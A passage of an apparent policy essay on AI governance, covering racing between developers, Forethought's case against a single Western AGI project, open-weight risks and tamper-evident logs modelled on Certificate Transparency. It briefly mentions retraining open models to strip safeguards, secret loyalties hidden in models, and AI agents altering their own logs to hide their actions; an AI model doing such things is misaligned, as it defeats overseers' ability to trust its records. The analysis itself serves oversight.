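Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their advice. Much of what people now call progress began with somebody ignoring the majority, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had first imagined a vote among his colleagues. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, builds on this concession. Both sides can be right about AI, because they have different acts in mind. An employee who wrongly reveals that a safety test went badly causes the company some embarrassment, and the company can answer the charge, but a company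 that wrongly publishes the weights of a dangerous model can't get them back. Having many people who can act alone is therefore useful when the act is exposing misconduct, but dangerous when it is releasing weights.

### Racing

So far the 5% has stayed the same however many developers there are, but competition may raise it. Suppose two companies have similar models and the market is worth 100. If they release together, each gets 50. If one skips its last safety tests and releases first, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Skipping the tests also leads to accidents that cost the company 10 on average, not counting any harm to the public. If its rival tests, a company makes 70 by skipping the tests and 50 by doing them. If its rival skips them, it makes 40 by skipping them too and 20 by doing them. Skipping earns more in both cases, so both companies skip the tests and end up with 40 each,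 although they would have had 50 each if both had tested.

Suppose this kind of pressure raised each developer's yearly risk from 5% to 8%. The chance that at least one of five fails would rise from 23% to 34%, and the chance that at least three fail would almost quadruple, to 0.45%. So racing makes leaks more likely and reduces the gain in reliability.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says that developers want to slow down and spend more on safety, or claim to, but that others would overtake them if they did. Anthropic gave essentially this reason when it dropped its promise to pause. The words "or claim to" matter because a company that never wanted to slow down can give the same excuse.

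A standard solution to this problem is to fine companies that skip the tests, which does not require changing the number of companies. In the example, a fine of more than 20 would make testing the better choice whatever the rival did. The regulator would need to be able to tell whether the tests took place and have authority over both companies. No regulator has authority over both American and Chinese developers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see three dangers in a race between the two countries: the United States might lose, the fear of falling behind might start a war, or humans might lose control of the resulting AI. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the United States should avoid provoking it to start. If they are right,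 a national project that merged all the American developers would end the race among them but might intensify the race with China.

### Forethought's argument against a single project

Some people in AI policy want such a merger. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether Western countries should combine their most advanced AI work into one project. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people can. The paper's argument depends on how a merger would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security.

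Forethought accepts that a single project would have no Western rivals to race against, but doubts that this would help much. Regulation could restrain racing among several companies, and competition sometimes improves safety. Companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can recognise them. But customers who know only what a developer tells them will struggle to recognise a safer model.

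The effect of a merger on the race with China is harder to predict, and Forethought leaves open whether it would make the race better or worse. Pooling all Western computing power might speed up the American effort, and a larger lead would leave more time to slow down later, when the AI became dangerous. But China might pool its own resources in response. The merged project might also be slow and bureaucratic, and a government that had justified it by the need to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause.

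Forethought is more confident that a merger of AI projects would concentrate power. The merger would remove the competitors who have both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice, including a secret loyalty hidden in a model. It would also remove the commercial pressure to sell the best models widely, so everyone outside the project would have weaker AI. And it would tie the project closely to the US government, and so to a single president. Careful design could reduce these effects, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. Forethought replies that a monopoly's leaders could end such arrangements whenever they changed their minds, whereas a company in a competitive market sells its best model because it would otherwise lose money.

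A single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer separate systems to defend, more money and the government's help. It would also be a more attractive target, perhaps sooner, and if it grew very large it would have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought expects the better security to stop weaker thieves more reliably than it stops China, which has the skill to try and would have a stronger motive. It also says the government could provide or require good security at several companies without merging them. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 lends this a little support, because it showed that Washington can make a private developer comply at once, but protecting several companies' data centres from foreign spies is much harder than having a product withdrawn.

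Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but its best guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. It says it would change its mind if it saw evidence such as that several projects can't be made secure, that regulation can't restrain racing between companies, or that China would not speed up much in response.

Readers are most likely to disagree about how to compare the dangers. Forethought puts the chance of doom from AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend at under 10%, lower than many others do, and admits that it has not worked through the comparison. Someone who puts the chance at 50% could accept every other step of the argument and still want a single project if it would greatly reduce this risk, which Forethought doubts.

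Forethought also does not think a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Forethought expects the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement to matter more than whether projects merge.

### The case for one project

A single project's greatest advantage is that it could stop development without falling behind rivals. A company with a worrying test result has to weigh a delay against its rivals' progress. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes the ability to stop a central priority. The proposed project would study how hard it is to make very capable AI reliably do what people intend, set measures of progress, and halt development if it was not on track to succeed in time.

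The most concrete plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which tries to get this advantage without giving one country all the power. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the largest training runs outside the project, and the project would hire one or more companies to do the work. Countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's models and a share of the profits, while those that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

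The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. For these, the American government would have to persuade five of the other eight founders, but the eight together could never outvote it. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder part of the key, so that decrypting them would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leader would have access to switches that shut the centres down.

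This plan centralises development but divides control among nine founding governments, and the arithmetic used for the five companies applies to them too. Unlocking the weights takes six founders, so a single corrupt or careless government can't do it. But if any founder could use the shutdown switches alone, one government could stop everything. If each of the nine has a 5% chance per year of doing so by mistake or out of malice, the chance of an unjustified shutdown is 37% per year. That risk may be acceptable for a safeguard against dictatorship, but the project would need a rule for switching the machines back on.

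The plan's author supports it only tentatively, and worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and the concentration of power. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* adds that a global project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation between states and could become very powerful compared with any one member. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, but this precedent is only partly reassuring. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Intelsat faced competition from national systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and became a private company in 2001. Rival satellites did the world no harm, but a project meant to prevent racing would fail if its monopoly eroded in the same way.

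In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit group of forecasters, proposed Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models, but in data centres that both governments could inspect and under a capability limit that both countries would raise at the same time. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that companies in several countries would reach similar capability, so that no single project could build an overwhelming lead, and that each country would regulate its own companies.

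Plan A would remove the incentive to rush while keeping rivals who might expose one another. It relies heavily on inspection. The forecasters estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a country hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. If the hidden share were much larger, or algorithms improved faster than they expect, the agreement would have less time to succeed. The contributor who wrote the introduction calls the scenario a wish list in which America makes only good choices.

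### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights spreads AI more widely than any other current practice. Anyone with enough computing power can then change the model and share it.

Outsiders can also examine such a model without the developer's permission. They can choose their own tests, repeat each other's, look at the calculations inside the model, and keep an old version for comparison. But many open-weight releases leave out the training data, so outsiders get only part of what the successful teams had in the hidden-objective experiment. Outsiders also can't learn from the weights how the company treated an internal warning or why it chose the release date.

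The drawback of releasing model weights is that nobody can recall them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which adds that users with bad intentions can remove safeguards more easily and that developers find it harder to monitor use. An update to its predecessor, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), cites research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples undid techniques meant to make open models resist misuse. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to switch off safeguards. A user can also weaken safeguards by accident when retraining a model on harmless data for an ordinary purpose.

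Defenders of open release reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports a case in their favour. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but other open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so the release added little on that test.

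Judging a release by how much danger it adds to what is already available works for a single release but not for a series. If each new open model is two points more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its own release changed little, yet after ten releases the public has a model that is twenty points more dangerous. The unilateralist's curse speeds this up, because the capable developer who is least worried takes the next step. Since the best open models trail the closed ones by well under a year, a closed developer's caution delays the spread of a dangerous ability by only months unless open developers hold back as well.

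Open weights also spread development less than they seem to. Thousands of companies may run their own copies, but if the copies all descend from a few base models, they inherit the same flaws. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that biases and security holes in those models can cause failures in many applications at once. By the counts that Szeląg and colleagues propose, such a model has many copies in many places but only one centre of training. Its users belong in the column with the shared fault in the table at the start of this section.

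A sensible compromise is to decide model by model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends releasing a model's weights only if it passes concrete safety tests. Openly releasing a model that translates documents or sorts medical records would do little harm and bring most of the benefits of dispersal. But if a model could help an amateur make a virus, letting even one malicious person get a copy is unacceptable.

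### Dispersal with limits

Several groups want to go further and hand AI to the communities it affects, who would own small models for particular tasks. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, an essay critical of this idea, asks who counts as the community for a model that people use everywhere. It also points out that activists and professionals are the most likely to attend meetings, and that somebody still has to pay for the computers, set technical standards and settle disputes. These are real difficulties, but companies and government departments face versions of them too.

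The essay favours the ideas of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation water without private ownership or state control. Many of the arrangements she studied failed. In those that lasted, the people who used the resource and suffered from its misuse made the rules. They watched one another as they worked, and they had several overlapping ways to catch cheats. Ostrom also found that local bodies often sat within larger ones. In eastern Spain, farmers' associations share out the water in each canal, and the water court of Valencia settles disputes between them. The court has met every Thursday for at least five centuries. Political scientists call a system with many centres of limited, overlapping authority polycentric.

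In AI, this would mean that a medical board refuses to certify clinics that use a tool its members think unsafe, an insurer charges those clinics more, and a hospital declines to buy the tool. None of them would need a new law, and a developer would have to satisfy all of them. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that farmers want the water to last, whereas a profession may call a technology unsafe because it threatens their jobs. Overlapping authority helps with this, since an insurer has no reason to protect doctors' jobs. It helps much less with the theft of weights, where the potential victims include people who have never dealt with the developer. The essay leaves that problem to states, and accepts that no number of such bodies can undo the concentration of frontier development.

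*Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen (Decentralization Research Center, October 2026), is more hopeful about decentralisation but reaches a similar conclusion about its limits. Drawing on 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards, it finds that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, and that working alternatives exist everywhere else. Many of the interviewees build these alternatives, and builders wrote the three case studies, so the evidence is stronger on whether the systems exist than on how well they would serve millions of people. The finding about chips and training is more persuasive, because it goes against what the centre would like to be true.

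Vance-Law and Bligen add that most of the alternatives do not depend on matching the few frontier systems and lie outside the safety debate about them. Dispersing development is easiest to defend for these alternatives, because one failure does limited damage and reliability matters more.

For frontier models, the case for dispersing oversight is stronger than the case for dispersing development. Unlike another developer, another overseer usually doesn't create a new place from which weights can leak, as long as it inspects the model on the developer's premises and takes no copy. Suppose a regulator, an insurer and an independent evaluator each have a 30% chance of missing a serious problem. If they work independently, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if they all rely on the same log, and the developer has altered it, all three may miss the problem.

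## How a ledger makes later changes to a record detectable

To check whether someone has altered a developer's log, overseers need to keep only one 32-byte hash, rather than a full copy, and later ask for a short proof. This works even if a single company runs the log. A blockchain becomes useful when the company might show different logs to different people or refuse entries it doesn't like.

### Chaining entries together

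Suppose the laboratory whose model succeeded at 12 tasks out of 100 keeps a safety log with four entries. In January it records its test plan, in March the result, in April a correction to the report, and in May the decision to release. Call the entries *e*₁ to *e*₄, and write *H* for the hash function as before. The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which the laboratory hashes each entry together with the previous hash:

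h₁ = H(e₁)

h₂ = H(h₁, e₂)

h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

h₄ = H(h₃, e₄)

If somebody changes the 12 to a 2 in June, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄ all change. An auditor who wrote down *h*₄ in May can recalculate it and see that something has changed.

But after changing the March entry, the laboratory can recalculate *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄ so that the chain is consistent again. The change is then detectable only if somebody outside the laboratory has kept one of the old values. The blocks of a blockchain also form a hash chain, and much of its security comes from the number of independent parties who hold copies.

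Hash chains are also slow to check. To confirm that the March result belongs to a chain of a million entries, the auditor has to fetch nearly all the others and hash them one after another.

### Merkle trees and their proofs

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ralph Merkle found a much faster arrangement, now called a Merkle tree. The laboratory hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash is left:

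A = H(e₁), B = H(e₂), C = H(e₃), D = H(e₄)

P = H(A, B), Q = H(C, D)

R = H(P, Q)

The last hash, *R*, is the root. It depends on every entry, so an auditor who keeps *R* has fixed the whole log.

Suppose the laboratory hands the auditor the March file and claims it is the one in the log. To prove this, it sends her *A* and *Q*, which together are called an inclusion proof. She hashes the file to get *B*, combines *A* and *B* to get *P*, and combines *P* and *Q* to get a root. If that root equals the *R* she kept, the file is in the log. A laboratory that had swapped the file would need to find other values that still lead to *R*, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. The auditor learns nothing about the other three entries apart from their hashes.

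The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds one level. A log with 2²⁰ entries (about a million) needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a specification for public logs of website certificates, requires software to put a 0 in front of every entry and a 1 in front of every pair before hashing them. Without these prefixes, someone could pass off the string made of *A* and *B* as a real entry, because its hash, *P*, appears in the tree.

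The auditor will also want to know, when she returns in August, whether the old entries are still there. By then the laboratory has added three more. It hashes these together into a value *T*, and the new root is

S = H(R, T)

The laboratory sends her *T*. She combines it with the *R* she kept in May and compares the result with *S*. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. Laurie and colleagues call this a consistency proof.

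One hash is enough here because the old tree of four entries is, unchanged, the left half of the new one. If the auditor had last visited in April, when the log had three entries, her old root would have been *H*(*P*, *C*), and the laboratory would have to send *P*, *C*, *D* and *T*. She would use *P* and *C* to rebuild her old root, and all four values to rebuild *S*. Because the same *P* and *C* appear in both calculations, the first three entries must be the same in both versions of the log. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash than the tree has levels, so 21 hashes are enough for a log of a million entries.

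The laboratory signs each root together with the date and the number of entries. If it later signs a root that does not extend an earlier one, the auditor can show both signed roots to a court or a newspaper. The laboratory would then have to admit the change or claim that somebody stole its signing key.

### Split views and witnesses

All these proofs compare the log a reader sees today with the log the same reader saw before. Suppose the model succeeded at 40 tasks. The laboratory could keep two logs from the start, one for the regulator with the true figure of 40 and one for customers with a false figure of 12. Each log would have its own root, and every proof from either log would be valid. Engineers call this a split view. The regulator and the customers can discover it only by comparing roots.

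Laurie and colleagues admit that their specification does not solve this problem, and say that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Readers could share roots with one another, a technique known as gossip, but the specification does not define a method for doing so.

A more organised solution is to appoint witnesses, independent organisations that each remember the last root they saw from a log. When the laboratory produces a new root, each witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the new root only if it extends the old one. Readers then ignore any root that too few witnesses have signed. Witnesses do not need to read the entries or know anything about AI, and each proof is less than a kilobyte, so a university library could do the job cheaply. A draft at the IETF, the body that writes technical standards for the internet, would build similar signatures into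 website certificates. Outside parties would sign an issuer's log after checking that it works correctly.

How many signatures readers should demand takes some thought. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers demand three signatures. Two contradictory roots need six signatures between them. Honest witnesses sign only one of the two, so five honest witnesses can supply only five, but a single dishonest one can sign both roots and supply the sixth. If readers demand four signatures, the two roots need eight, and three witnesses would have to cheat. With *n* witnesses and a requirement of *t* signatures, a split view takes at least

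2t − n

dishonest witnesses. A higher requirement has a cost, though. With four signatures out of five, any two witnesses who go offline or refuse to sign can bring the log to a halt.

### What consensus adds

A witnessed log still has one operator, who can refuse or delay an entry or switch the log off, and the witnesses cannot add the entry themselves. On a blockchain, the maintainers choose new entries together, so someone turned away by one maintainer can go to another. Allen and colleagues consider this resistance to censorship the most distinctive feature of blockchains, and they also credit blockchains with staying online. Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, although some other blockchains have had several.

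Consensus also settles conflicts between entries. Digital cash needs this because someone may send the same coin to two people, and the maintainers then have to decide which payment counts. A safety record seldom needs it, because if the laboratory commits to two different results for the same test, readers will want to see both.

Consensus is valuable when parties the operator might want to silence, such as a whistleblower, a competitor or a foreign government, need to write to the record. It adds much less when only the laboratory writes to the record, because the laboratory can leave out an entry by not submitting it.

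The laboratory can also combine the two designs by running its own log and posting the latest root on a public blockchain once a day. The root is always 32 bytes, so the fee doesn't depend on how many entries were added that day. The blockchain then serves as a witness that anyone can consult, and if the laboratory posts two contradictory roots, both are visible. Readers do have to know which blockchain account belongs to the laboratory. Otherwise, it could post one root from an account the regulator checks and a different root from an account customers check.

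| Type of record | Whom readers must trust | Cost | Speed | Confidentiality | What happens if the people in charge collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed internal log | The developer | Lowest | Immediate | Complete | The developer can rewrite the log alone, and only someone who kept an old root will notice |
| Witnessed transparency log | The operator to accept entries, and enough of the witnesses to check honestly | Low: one operator and a little work for each witness | A signed receipt at once, the entry itself some time later | Public, though the entries can be hashes | The operator and enough witnesses can show different logs to different readers |
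| Permissioned ledger | More than two-thirds of the members | Moderate: every member runs a copy, and all must agree on the rules | Usually seconds | Members can keep it to themselves | Enough members can rewrite the record or refuse entries, and outsiders may have no copy to compare |
| Public blockchain | Most of the maintainers, and the software they run | A fee for each entry, and many computers repeating the same work | From seconds to about an hour | Public, though the entries can be hashes | A large enough group can block entries or reverse recent ones, but many outsiders will see a reversal |

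Of the options in this table, the witnessed log seems to offer the best trade-off for a developer's own safety record. A permissioned ledger suits a group whose members distrust one another but want to keep outsiders out. It is a poor fit for public accountability unless the group also publishes its roots.

### Certificate Transparency

Website certificates are the best precedent, because transparency logs have recorded them on a huge scale for more than a decade. When someone visits a bank's website, the bank's server presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the server belongs to the bank. Browsers accept certificates from many such companies, and for a long time any of them could vouch for any website without the owner's knowledge. An attacker therefore needed to break into only one of these companies, and could choose the one with the weakest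 security.

In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority. According to MIT Technology Review's *Fake certificates reveal flaws in the Internet's security*, one account with a weak password could control all of its certificate servers. The intruders made certificates for websites they did not own, including Google's. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the break-in, found that attackers had used the Google certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran.

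Laurie recounts in *Certificate Transparency* that DigiNotar had known of the breach since at least 19 July, but the Google certificate did not come to light until 28 August. Investigators counted 531 fraudulent certificates, which covered 344 domain names according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. There may have been more, because DigiNotar did not have records of everything the intruders had issued. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla changed their browsers to reject DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt by 20 September.

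A better internal log might have helped the investigators, but it would not have warned anyone in Iran. The owners of the 344 domains could not find out that a company they had never dealt with was vouching for impostors. Engineers at Google set out to give them a way to find out. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2013), the specification also known as RFC 6962, describes their design. Its 2021 successor, RFC 9162, changes many details but keeps the basic scheme.

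Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a signed draft to one or more public logs. Each log's operator checks that the draft comes from a recognised authority and returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time. The authority attaches the timestamps to the certificate, and the visitor's browser checks for them. Anyone can download the logs and search them for particular domain names. Anyone who has seen a timestamp can demand an inclusion proof, and an operator that cannot supply one has broken its promise.

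The scheme has some gaps. Laurie and colleagues calculate that an attacker can use a bad certificate for up to twice the promised delay before outsiders can see it. If the delay is 24 hours, that is two days, far less than the weeks the DigiNotar attackers had. A log operator could also conspire with an authority and never publish the entry, so browsers require timestamps from several logs. An overview, also called *Certificate Transparency*, points out that this safeguard fails if one organisation runs all the logs. For a time, Chrome therefore required one timestamp from a Google log and one from another operator's log.

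Adoption took several years. Google's first log dates from March 2013, according to the project's website, Certificate Transparency. In 2015 Chrome began to require logging for certificates with "extended validation", for which the authority investigates the owner more thoroughly. Chrome widened the rule to all new certificates in 2018. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency two years on* (2020) reports that there were 35 usable logs by then, and that authorities had logged about 3.3 billion certificates since 2015.

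The logs soon revealed unauthorised certificates from a much larger company than DigiNotar. In September 2015 Google found a log entry for a google.com certificate that it had never requested. Thawte, an authority owned by the security company Symantec, had created the certificate during a test. Symantec checked its records and reported 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google searched the public logs for a few minutes and found more. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

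Google then demanded that Symantec log every certificate it issued. After further problems surfaced in 2017, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's certificates in stages, finishing in late 2018, and Symantec sold the business. This case had every part of accountability as Bovens defines it. Symantec had to explain itself to a forum that could check the explanation against a record Symantec did not control, and the forum could impose a penalty that would put any certificate authority out of business.

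That forum was a handful of browser makers. They had destroyed DigiNotar's business within weeks, but they took more than a year over Symantec because a sudden ban would have broken many websites. Google was also in an odd position because it wrote the specification, ran logs, made the leading browser and owned the domain in the test certificate. Although anyone could inspect the record, the power to punish was highly concentrated, and a looser group probably could not have forced hundreds of companies to publish their work.

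### Why it worked, and what AI lacks

Browsers gave certificate authorities a reason to log every certificate by rejecting unlogged ones, so an authority that leaves one out mostly hurts itself and its customers. Tests of AI models are different, because a laboratory learns the result even if it doesn't log the test. A cloud provider or a regulator could create a similar incentive by refusing models that lack a logged test report, but it would not know how many other tests the laboratory had run and not disclosed.

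It also mattered that domain owners had a motive to check the logs and the knowledge to judge what they found. Google knew at once that it had not asked Thawte for a certificate. Laurie and colleagues stress that the logs do not detect problems on their own, and a timestamp does not guarantee that anybody has checked the entry. An entry reading "12 out of 100" has no obvious counterpart to the domain owner, who could tell from experience whether it is right. The laboratory's staff know, and perhaps an outside evaluator who was present.

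Finally, the entries were public. Certificates contain little that is secret, although attackers can read the logs to learn the names of servers that a company has not announced. AI developers have more to keep secret, and would probably log hashes instead of files. Outsiders could then check a file that the developer chose to show them against its hash, but they could not search the log for something suspicious in the way that Google searched for problems with Symantec's certificates. Giving a regulator or evaluator access to the files under a duty of confidence would restore some of this ability to search.

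Certificate Transparency does all this without a blockchain. Each log has one operator, and if that operator misbehaves, browsers stop trusting the log and rely on others.

### The case against blockchains

Many proposals for blockchains need only an append-only log, or even an ordinary database. The 2018 paper "Do You Need a Blockchain?", by the computer scientists Karl Wüst and Arthur Gervais, gives a set of questions for deciding whether a project needs a blockchain (set out in Gerard 2018, *Do you need a Blockchain?*). A project can do without one if it does not need to store information about its current state, if only one party writes to the record, or if the writers can rely on a trusted third party who is always online. If none of these applies and some of the writers are unknown, a public blockchain may make sense. If none applies and all the writers are known but do not trust one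 another, a permissioned ledger may be enough.

A laboratory that records its own tests fails the second question because it is the only writer. If five American developers share a record, there are several writers, but a regulator could serve as the trusted third party. Under these questions, a ledger is suitable only where no trusted third party exists. An agreement between the United States and China to inspect each other's data centres, as in Plan A, might qualify. The writers would be known but would not trust each other, and neither government would let the other keep the only copy.

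Gerard, a persistent critic of cryptocurrency, thinks even these questions justify a blockchain for too many projects, because they omit the option of an append-only log without consensus. His example is Git, a 2005 program that programmers use to keep the history of their code. Git links versions by hashes, so a change to an old version alters all the later hashes, and developers routinely copy the entire history. He repeats a joke by a Reddit user who applied the questions to the source code of the Linux operating system. The code has many writers, some of them unknown, who do not want to be online all the time, so the answers lead to a public blockchain, even though Git has handled the code for years.

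Git's users still rely on whoever hosts the project, because the host could send each of them a different version, as a commenter on Gerard's post pointed out. Witnesses can deal with this kind of split view, so it isn't a reason to use a blockchain. Gerard is also too quick to assume that a central authority will always be available. He is right about the World Food Programme, which was the only user of its private blockchain, but rival states have no central authority over them.

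Schneier (2019), in *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology*, argues more broadly that Bitcoin only moves trust from people and institutions to cryptography, software, computers and networks, which are often single points of failure themselves. He is responding to the claim by Bitcoin's inventor to have built a payment system that did not rely on trust. Most people cannot audit the code, he adds, and they have nobody to appeal to when it goes wrong.

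According to Schneier, societies get people to behave well through morals, reputation, institutions and security systems. A blockchain is a security system and cannot replace the other three. People remain in charge of it. When a thief exploited a faulty smart contract on Ethereum in 2016, the community changed the ledger's rules to reverse the theft. Control also tends to become concentrated. With Bitcoin, a few large operations did most of the maintenance and one company made most of the hardware.

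Schneier calls permissioned ledgers uninteresting because engineers had studied shared append-only records for decades before anyone called them blockchains. Amer disagrees in *Why private blockchains are interesting*. Schneier's point is a good argument against the hype, but a permissioned ledger can be the right tool for two hostile governments even if every part of it dates from the 1980s.

Some of Schneier's other objections apply more to money than to accountability. Someone who loses the key to a Bitcoin wallet loses the savings in it, but a laboratory that loses its signing key has to announce a new one, and its old entries stay on the ledger. Some ledgers have also become cheaper to run. Ethereum gave up mining in 2022 and now uses a tiny fraction of the electricity it did when he wrote.

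His most damaging remark for the use of ledgers in AI, made in passing, is that "manipulating audit data is probably not your major security risk." DigiNotar's records and Symantec's first report were both incomplete, but altered entries were not the main problem in either case. If developers mostly fail by not testing, not recording or not disclosing, a record that nobody can alter solves a minor problem. It could matter more for AI agents that have access to their own logs, since they might try to alter the logs to hide what they did.

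Schneier made the same case to an audience of blockchain developers in December 2018, according to *How Blockchain Changes the Nature of Trust* (Shein, 2019), published on the Linux Foundation's website. The foundation now hosts Proof-of-Control, the Advanced AI Society's draft standard, and Roberts lists Schneier among the society's advisers. Schneier does not seem to have publicly explained how this role fits with his earlier views.

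Schneier may not have changed his mind. The Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust notice promises tamper-evident evidence, which a witnessed log can provide without a blockchain, and his 2019 essay includes audit systems among the security tools that society needs. He also has another reason to care about who checks AI companies. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard, where he is an affiliate, summarises an article in which he and David Lie oppose giving private companies unilateral control over AI that affects security and safety. But this is guesswork about his motives, and his name on an advisory board does not answer his essay's closing question of what the system would look like without a blockchain.

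## What the current proposals would record about AI systems

Proposals for better records of AI would cover how a company made a model, what a developer has promised, or what an AI agent does in use. At least one company already keeps records of how it makes its models, and several firms sell records of agents' actions. The promises of frontier developers probably matter more to the public, but the main designs published in 2026 leave them out.

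### How a company made a model

FICO, the American company behind a widely used credit score, has a working system. In FICO's *How to Use Blockchain to Build Responsible AI*, the system's principal inventor says he wanted to fix poor record-keeping at banks. A data scientist would often build a model alone and choose its variables. When the scientist left, the bank typically deleted the files, and nobody could say what data the model relied on or whether anyone had checked it.

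In 2010 he began requiring a tracking document for every model, and he later adapted the method to a blockchain. FICO applied for a patent on it in 2018 and received it in 2023. Before work starts, managers write down what the model must achieve, for example a 30% improvement in catching fraud on purchases made without the physical card. They assign each task to a named scientist. The ledger records which code the scientists reused or changed, which tests they ran, which manager approved the work and when the inventor signed off on it. FICO releases no model until every step is complete. If the rules on a variable change, staff can look up every model in use that contains it.

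This is accountability in Bovens's sense, but only within the company. The scientists answer to managers who can refuse to release their model, but the system does not make FICO answer to the people whose loans its models affect. An outside auditor could use the record if FICO allowed it. FICO does not say that any outsider holds a copy, and without an outside copy the company could in principle rewrite the ledger. Most of the benefit probably comes from the rule against releasing unfinished models, which an ordinary database could enforce. FICO gives no figures for how many errors the system has caught.

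A frontier developer could keep a similar record of its training data, code, tests and approvals. After an accident, an investigator could use it to find out who approved a release despite a bad test result. The investigator would learn less about the model itself than from FICO's record, because FICO's scientists choose variables one at a time, whereas nobody individually chooses the billions of numbers in a language model. FICO's inventor suggests that such records will also help eradicate "hallucinations", the false statements that language models make with confidence. That seems optimistic, since recording who approved a model does not make its answers more accurate.

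*Sovereign-by-Design A Reference Architecture for AI and Blockchain Enabled Systems* (Esposito, Marchesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version for governments and organisations that want to control their own AI. It would record model versions, the origins of training data and similar events, but would put only selected evidence on the ledger to limit the cost. The paper argues that a blockchain is necessary because accountability cannot be reliably enforced at the scale of a whole system without a distributed, tamper-resistant layer. Certificate Transparency is a counterexample, because it helped hold hundreds of companies to account without a blockchain. The paper accepts that blockchains do not replace audits, and it is a position paper without an implementation.

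### What a developer has promised

A developer may promise to run certain tests, to delay a release if the results are bad, or to limit the computing power used in a training run. Suppose the laboratory's January test plan said it would delay release if the model succeeded at more than 10 of the 100 tasks, and in March the model succeeded at 12. If the plan existed only in the laboratory's files, someone could change the 10 to a 15 in April. A cryptographic commitment published in January would expose the change once the laboratory had to reveal the plan.

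Commitments are most useful for things that a developer has a good reason to keep private for a while. The laboratory could publish the limit of 10 and commit only to the 100 tasks, which would become useless as a test if they leaked into the training data of other models. It could also commit to an incident report on the day its staff wrote it, even if the police or its lawyers wanted the report kept secret for a month. Readers would later know that nobody had softened the report in the meantime, but not whether it was honest when it was written.

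Before a training run, the developer could declare that it will use 20,000 chips for 60 days, or 28.8 million chip-hours. If it rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, an inspector could compare the declaration with the cloud provider's bill. A bill for 40 million chip-hours would leave 11.2 million unaccounted for. The ledger would prevent the developer from changing its declaration later, but the inspector would discover the discrepancy only from the bill.

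*Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) notes that some existing regulations require developers to report on their own systems, and warns that such reports do not replace outside verification. A commitment fixes a report at a certain date, but the report still comes from the developer. The paper also recommends protecting whistleblowers so that employees can credibly confirm or deny their employers' claims. For example, if a developer declares only one of two training runs, an employee may be the only person outside management who knows about the other.

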